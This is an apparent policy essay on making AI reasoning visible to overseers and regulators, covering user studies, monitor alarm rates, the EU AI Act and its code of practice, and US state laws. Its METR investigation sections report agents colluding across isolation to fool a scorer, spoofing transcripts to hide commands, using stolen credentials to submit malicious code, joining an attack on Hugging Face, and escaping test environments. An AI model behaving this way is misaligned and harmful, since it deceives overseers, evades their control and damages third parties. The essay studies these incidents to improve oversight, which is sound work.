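Skill matters, as the bird experiment shows, but it may not protect people from persuasive reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. Overall, the AI's wrong suggestions misled the tutors less often. But when participants saw only the AI's written reasoning, without a label giving its verdict, the two groups did not differ significantly.

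The way an AI's reasoning is displayed can help or hurt people's ability to catch its errors, depending on the task. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people the same reasoning either as organised text or as a diagram that linked each conclusion to the points for and against it. Participants answered a puzzle themselves, then read the reasoning and could change their answer. In word puzzles, the share of wrong AI conclusions that people followed was 14 percentage points lower with the diagram than with the text, and 20 points lower when the puzzle was hard. In visual pattern puzzles, people with the diagram corrected the AI's errors 23 percentage points less often, probably because it drew their attention away from the picture.

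Participants again preferred the format that worked less well for them. Those with the diagram found it more demanding and less satisfying in the word puzzles, where it helped, and more engaging in the visual puzzles. A company that chooses its oversight screen by asking staff which they prefer could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes an interactive display that marks doubtful steps in a model's reasoning and the later steps that depend on them. One participant, an expert in her own field but not in AI, used it on a 97-step calculation. She traced a series of impossible values back to an earlier subtraction mistake and saw that the model had repeatedly tried to correct itself. This is a single case, but it suggests that people outside AI companies can sometimes make use of long reasoning.

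There is less evidence about time and authority. Sessions in the diagram experiment averaged 47 minutes and included 15 puzzles, a tutorial and two surveys, so participants had at most about three minutes per puzzle. They were also free to reject the AI's conclusion. These experiments did not test what happens when an overseer's manager complains about every override.

Green is right that a law cannot assume overseers will catch errors. But the findings vary too much with the reader, task and display to show that overseers never can. The hospital could test its own staff by mixing deliberately wrong results into the tool's output and counting how many the overseer catches with and without the reasoning.

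### When there is too much to read

AI agents can produce far more reasoning than anyone could read. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to understand what had happened. OpenAI gave them the raw reasoning from about 1,300 agent runs, many of them millions of tokens long.

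A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, but reading every run would have taken one person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, even if each run had been only a million tokens long.

The researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They tried to check this work, but it was often hard to follow, and the agents did not always highlight the most important findings. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the agent analysing that run did not clearly say that this was deceptive.

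METR could not rule out deliberate deception in the analysis either, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the reading, was also one of the models in the attack. But METR judged that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI.

The person overseeing such agents will therefore mostly read passages that another model has selected. Access to the raw reasoning is still valuable because it lets people check the selection against the original. But selected passages can mislead too, and METR found short excerpts hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

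### What an overseer needs to sort alarms

Suppose the hospital uses an AI agent for 100,000 small tasks a year, such as requesting references and arranging interviews. In 100 of these tasks, the agent breaks a rule by opening an applicant's health record. A monitoring model checks every task, catching 80% of the violations and wrongly flagging 1% of the other tasks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
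|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

By the standards of OpenAI's tests, this is a good monitor, with a g-mean² score of 0.80 × 0.99, or about 0.79. Yet only 80 of its 1,079 alarms (7.4%) are real, because bad runs are so rare that even a 1% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. An overseer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 93% of the time. After a few weeks of false alarms, many people would probably start dismissing most of them unread.

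The overseer needs more than a warning and a score to sort the alarms properly. For example, if the monitor flags a run because the agent's reasoning contains the words "40 days' sick leave", the agent might have opened the health record, or the applicant might have mentioned her illness in her covering letter. The flagged sentence looks the same in both cases. The overseer needs the log of the agent's actions to see which files it opened, the letter to see what the applicant wrote, and the agent's instructions to see what it was allowed to do.

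The surrounding reasoning might show what the log cannot, such as whether the agent opened the record by mistake and closed it again or went looking for the applicant's medical history. These cases call for different responses, even if the agent broke the rule in both. A summary saying that the agent "reviewed the applicant's background" would not distinguish them.

At three minutes per alarm, the work would take about 54 hours a year, which one employee could manage. At ten minutes it would take 180 hours. The overseer will also make mistakes. Suppose she recognises 70% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 15% of the false ones, about the same rates as Park's participants had with contradictions. She would pass on 56 real cases and about 150 false ones for closer investigation. Real cases would make up 27% of those she passed on, compared with 7.4% of all alarms, but she would dismiss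 24 real ones. If the evidence lay in something the reasoning left out, and she recognised only 40% of the real alarms, she would dismiss 48.

Improving the monitor might therefore help her more than improving her screen. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the proper runs, it would raise about 180 alarms a year, 44% of them real. She could then spend 18 minutes on each in the same 54 hours. Since monitors generally do better when they can read the chain of thought, raw reasoning may benefit an overseer most when a monitor reads it first.

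She would still learn nothing about the 20 bad runs that triggered no alarm. A random check of 1,000 unflagged runs would probably find none of them, since only about one in 5,000 is bad. The hospital would need a different safeguard for those runs, such as a technical block on opening health records.

### Which readers, tasks and displays benefit

People seem to gain most from seeing reasoning when they can follow it but do not already know the answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged 47% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 52% when they also saw a summary of the reasoning, and 62% when they saw the raw reasoning. Participants who said they knew the answer immediately did best without reasoning, at 80%, compared with 64% with it. These groups were small, but the pattern makes sense, since someone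 who already knows the answer has little to gain from reading an argument for it.

An experienced recruiter should probably judge each application before she sees the tool's result, so that she can compare two opinions instead of looking for faults in one. The tool's reasoning becomes useful to her when the two disagree. It also helps the overseer find out why the tool keeps making a certain kind of mistake, which takes more than a judgement on each result.

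Showing reasoning helps overseers most with tasks whose steps they can check, such as comparing dates, applying a stated rule or tracing an agent's actions. It helps less when the verdict is a matter of opinion, such as whether an applicant would fit into the team, because overseers then tend to trust reasoning that matches their own view.

For the hospital, a good display would put short passages of raw reasoning next to the parts of the application they refer to, with the full reasoning available on request. It would also give the best argument against the result. The overseer should be able to rerun an application from the same screen with one detail changed, in case the reasoning omits the deciding factor.

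## Can inspection by regulators and outside evaluators replace visibility to users?

A developer could hide its models' raw reasoning from the public and still show it to regulators and outside evaluators who must keep it confidential. Legal scholars call this qualified transparency. It answers most of the developers' objections to disclosure, since an inspector does not build competing models and has no use for a dangerous passage. Inspectors can also compare thousands of cases, which nobody at a single hospital could do. But they examine models and incidents, usually before release or after something has gone wrong, while the hospital's overseer has to judge results as they come in.

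### Who can demand access under the AI Act

| Article | Who gets access | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | National market surveillance authorities | A high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data; source code only if it is necessary and other checks have failed |
| 91 | The Commission | A general-purpose model's documentation, and further information needed to assess the developer's compliance |
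| 92 | The AI Office and experts appointed by the Commission | The model itself, through a developer interface or other technical means, including source code |

None of these articles mentions a chain of thought. In the hospital example, the market surveillance authority could demand the software company's documentation and test data under Article 74, but the company cannot hand over reasoning it never received. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75 of the Act as adopted in 2024 lets it ask the AI Office to get that information from the model's developer. The raw reasoning about one applicant could arguably count as such information, provided the developer has kept it.

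Under Article 92, the AI Office could run the model on test applications and read what the model writes. It can do this only if documents were not enough to assess the developer's compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models). If a developer refuses access, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

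In return, Article 78 requires authorities to keep the developer's trade secrets confidential, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it.

This secrecy can also weaken the inspection. A developer can argue that an authority does not strictly need the raw reasoning because tests would answer its question. An authority that gets the reasoning can order the software company to correct the tool, but it cannot simply forward the developer's secrets to the hospital. The hospital and the applicant would have to trust that the authority had read the right passages and understood them. That is better than trusting the developer, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but outsiders still could not check the conclusion.

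### What the EU code of practice requires

Developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted its safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

The chapter refers to models' reasoning in several places:

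| Part of the chapter | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Measure 3.5, monitoring after release | Developers should consider monitoring "hidden chains-of-thought" themselves. They must give outside evaluators free access to the chains of thought of their most capable released version, and of the version with the fewest safeguards, where these are available. |
| Measure 5.1, safeguards | Possible safeguards include removing training data that could make reasoning unfaithful, and new methods for making reasoning transparent. |
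| Measure 7.5, reports to the AI Office | Developers must report important changes in the risks, for example if people find the model's reasoning harder to read. |
| Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, evaluations | Internal and outside evaluation teams get access to the chain of thought and the model's internal calculations, "as appropriate". |
| Glossary | Reasoning that evaluators can read, and that represents the model's inner workings, can help make test results valid. |

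Under the chapter, developers may thus hide reasoning from the public, but in exchange they are expected to monitor it and let some outsiders read it. Measure 3.5 firmly commits signatories to giving outsiders this access, except for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The safeguards in Measure 5.1 are only examples, so a signatory could choose others.

Astra writes less of its reasoning than its predecessor. One of the examples in Measure 7.5 is reasoning that becomes harder for people to read, which arguably includes missing reasoning, so OpenAI should have told the AI Office about the change. Another example is a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency, so if Astra uses recurrent depth, as reported, the AI Office may know more about the design than the public does. The chapter requires developers to publish only a summary of their reports,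 and only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risks.

The AI Office receives the full report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. But the chapter does not specify whether these samples must include the chain of thought. A developer could send only the model's answers, and the office would have to notice that the reasoning was missing and ask for it.

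The chapter also protects outside evaluators who monitor models after release. Developers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators for publishing findings if the evaluators follow certain rules. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations before release. But a developer that looks for qualified evaluators and finds none can go ahead without them if it accounts for the added uncertainty.

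This depends on having enough people to read the reports. When the Commission published the code in 2025, the experts who led the drafting praised the AI Office's staff but warned that there were few of them. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### Three levels of access

The code leaves "appropriate" access largely undefined. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the code's definition of "appropriate".

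| Level | What evaluators can do | Standard in the code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Send requests, read answers and raw reasoning, test versions with fewer safeguards, switch safety filters on and off | Best practice | At least 20 business days |
| 2, grey-box | Also retrain the model on their own data and see how likely it considered each possible token | State of the art | At least 20 business days |
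| 3, white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations, and read full internal test reports | More innovative | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues place raw reasoning in the lowest level of access, which they consider the minimum, so an evaluator who cannot read it has too little access by their standard. They argue that reading raw reasoning helps evaluators tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it refused to try.

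The higher levels matter because raw reasoning does not include what a model never wrote down. If the hiring model inferred an applicant's family status without mentioning it, an evaluator with white-box access might find signs of this in the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model. They thought level 2 was clearly feasible for developers.

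Evaluators have often had far less time than the code recommends. The UK AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That may be enough to run existing tests, but Charnock and colleagues think even three weeks is usually too short to design new ones or repeat those that fail. Evaluators would gain little from access to the reasoning without time to read it, especially when each test produces thousands of words.

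### What METR learned from OpenAI's raw reasoning

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can learn from raw reasoning. OpenAI had given its agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Most of these agents later joined the attack.

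The agents' reasoning and messages indicated that many already knew how to produce the correct answer, and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Their actions alone might have suggested that they wanted to steal the answers. To prevent a repeat, an investigator needs to know their actual motive, because better protection of the answers would not have removed it.

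The raw reasoning was also valuable because the record of actions was not fully reliable. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, so they developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. METR found such false entries, all of them small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts. In one case, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". The agent then wrote in its reasoning that the trick had worked. If a hospital's log contained only an agent's actions, a false entry of this kind might deceive the overseer completely.

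The agents were inclined to falsify the record but did not seem inclined to manipulate their reasoning. METR is unsure why, but suggests that OpenAI's effort to avoid training on chains of thought may have led the agents to reason without regard to whether a scorer might read it. This gives some support to OpenAI's argument that reasoning stays informative if developers don't train on it, but it does not support keeping the reasoning secret.

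OpenAI was unusually open in this investigation. METR spoke in depth with nine of its researchers, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to examine more data. But OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and METR and OpenAI agreed to limit it to seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned corrections were adequate. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.

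According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should also be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier incidents. Raw reasoning can show what the agents were trying to do, but these further steps might show why they had learned to do it.

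The public saw little of the reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version to protect its intellectual property, and METR had to paraphrase others. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that OpenAI's own report contained essentially no direct quotations from the models' reasoning. Without the outside investigation, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's description of what its agents were thinking.

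### How independent are invited evaluators?

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms of access vary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes. Later reviews had different terms.

In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions.

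The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They did not attribute the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Confidential access changed their opinion, even though they saw only a document Anthropic had written.

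METR had taken on this review before Anthropic announced much wider access on 15 October. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff had received nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

A developer can still remove confidential information from an outside evaluator's public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep other AI developers from benefiting. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, but readers could not judge that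 evidence themselves.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But the review found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with deep access can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion, which is good evidence that the arrangement is more than a formality.

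In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Just Security, 2026), Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that a company can stop inviting an evaluator whose reports it dislikes. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But it acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its decisions in drafting and redacting the report, although METR stands by its conclusions.

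A regulator with legal powers can inspect without an invitation, but it needs money and skilled staff, or help from organisations such as METR. Semafor reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI tokens, roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 agent runs, which OpenAI paid for. An authority might manage this for one serious incident, but it could not examine every complaint about a hiring tool as thoroughly.

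### American laws and the duty to keep evidence

In the United States, state laws are the closest equivalent to the EU's rules for the most capable models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of such models to report certain safety incidents to state authorities. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing their safety standards.

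LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that these laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. This matters for hidden reasoning because the developer may hold the only readable copy. Suppose a developer deletes raw reasoning after 30 days and discovers on day 40 that its agents have attacked another company. It could promptly report everything it knew, but nobody could find out what the agents had been trying to do. METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI still had the transcripts.

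The EU code is somewhat better. Signatories must keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, and the code mentions that evidence can disappear before anyone notices an incident. But it sets no retention period for ordinary raw reasoning. A sensible rule would require developers to keep the reasoning of high-risk agents for some months, and to preserve it as soon as they suspect a problem. This would reduce privacy, since the reasoning may contain speculation about people's health or families, so access would have to be tightly restricted.

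State reporting duties may also miss important incidents. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the EU's AI Office, and mentions recent assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

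Critics of SB 53 also object that nobody has to verify what companies report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law sets no minimum for a company's safety commitments and lets the company drop one by publishing a new policy. A developer could therefore promise to monitor its models' reasoning and later withdraw the promise without breaking the law. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* adds that developers must provide a risk assessment for each model but not the specifics of any risk, which leaves employees to report those.

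The forum post *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* argues that New York's law has a similar weakness. A developer can comply by hiring either rigorous evaluators or consultants who only tick boxes. A developer also has a reason to promise little, because breaking its own framework is a violation. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit, and a new California law creates a framework for independent organisations that can test models before release. Auditors will still need access to raw reasoning to check claims about monitoring.

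In July 2026, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* described a federal bill, the Frontier Act, that would displace state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsor's summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws. The post warned that if a court struck down the bill's transparency duties, the ban on state rules could survive, leaving no federal or state requirements in those areas.

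The bill had not displaced the state laws when LaRoche described them in September. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was still discussing a rival draft that had leaked from Anthropic. Mowshowitz doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The state laws are therefore still the ones to plan for, though they may not last.

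### Should the law set a minimum standard of monitorability?

Access to a model's reasoning is of little use if the model writes almost none. Some reformers therefore want the law to protect people's ability to scrutinize AI systems as well as their access to existing records. O'Keefe and Winter base their case on a series of incidents in 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they cite Anthropic agents that ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and a Google model that escaped from a testing environment and hacked several companies. When agents can act this way, investigators need a way to find out what the agents were trying to achieve.

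The mildest minimum standard would require developers to measure monitorability and report any decline, which would turn the example in Measure 7.5 of the EU code into a firm duty. A stricter standard would prohibit the release of a model that scored below a certain level, unless the developer had another reliable way to detect misconduct. A law could also require OpenAI to disclose the limit it has set for any further decline in monitorability and to let an outsider check the measurements.

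It is hard to choose a measure that developers cannot easily satisfy without making their models safer. In the earlier hiring example, a monitor caught 40 of 100 cases in which a gap had decided the result, with few false alarms, giving the model a score of about 0.40. If the law required 0.50, the model would fail. If the developer switched to a better monitor that caught 60 cases with the same number of false alarms, the score would rise to about 0.59 and the model would pass, although its reasoning had not changed. A regulator would have to specify the monitor and the tests as well as the required score, then keep replacing them as models changed.

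Guan and colleagues, who developed the measure, warn that monitorability may be fragile under new training methods and data, so a model that passes could fail after a later update. Developers might also start training models to score well, which could encourage false explanations that happen to match the answers. OpenAI uses monitors to flag risky actions and misalignment while training and evaluating Astra, but it is unclear how reliably they catch important problems.

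A deeper objection is that understanding how a system works is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it safely. Doctors have long prescribed paracetamol without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because trials and experience have established which doses are safe. Readable reasoning, meanwhile, can't prevent harm unless someone acts on it in time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing, but the attack continued until Hugging Face cut off their access.

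This objection is stronger for tools that give one score at a time than for long-running agents. The software company can run thousands of test applications through its hiring tool, find that gaps harm applicants, and correct the problem without understanding how the model works internally. An agent that works for days across many computer systems can get into situations that no test covered. Unlike a drug, it may also recognize a test and behave differently. A minimum standard therefore makes most sense for long-running agents with wide powers. For a tool that gives one score at a time, the law would do better to require good tests of the results and let companies use a simple formula with no chain of thought.

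### What inspection could do for the hospital

Inspectors are better placed than the hospital to notice a pattern. Suppose the hiring tool sorts 20,000 applications a year for all its customers, and a gap in employment decides the result in 5% of them. The model's chain of thought includes the gap as a reason in 40% of those cases, so 2% of all its chains of thought contain the evidence. A hospital overseer who read 20 chains of thought would have a 33% chance of finding at least one such case. An inspector who read 500 would expect to find about ten and would almost certainly notice the problem.

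But by then the tool would already have marked down many applicants. If the inspection were at the end of the year, the gap would have decided the results of about 1,000 applications, and most of the jobs would be filled. The inspector could order the company to correct the tool for future applicants, but an overseer who could see the reason for a doubtful result might have moved one applicant to the first group the same afternoon.

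Much of the existing inspection would not cover the hiring tool. The EU code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, not to the systems other companies build with them. It names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but an evaluator who spends 20 days testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon will not learn how it treats a payroll clerk with a career break.

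The code requires developers to monitor a model inside a finished system only if they provide or deploy that system themselves. In the hospital example, the software company provides it. The market surveillance authority can inspect the tool, but it too would normally look at documents, tests and complaints. Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee a system can interpret its output and override it while it is in use. An inspection months later does not give the hospital's overseer that ability.

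Inspection could still help overseers if some of its results reached them. For example, an outside evaluator could compare 1,000 of the hiring model's chains of thought with the summaries that customers receive. If the summaries left out an important point against the applicant in 300 cases, the evaluator could publish that rate and the types of points omitted without revealing any raw reasoning. The software company could include the finding in its instructions, so the overseer would know to rerun an application whenever a summary mentioned only "work history".

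The EU code does not require this comparison, although the access in Measure 3.5 would supply half of the material. The evaluator would need both the summaries and the raw text, and permission to publish results about both. The hospital would also need prompt notice of changes to the summarizer, since a new version could make last month's error rate useless.

When an agent is about to send a rejection email, the overseer needs grounds for judging that particular email before it goes out. Even an accurate error rate is not enough for this, and an outside body that reads the reasoning a month later cannot supply those grounds in time.
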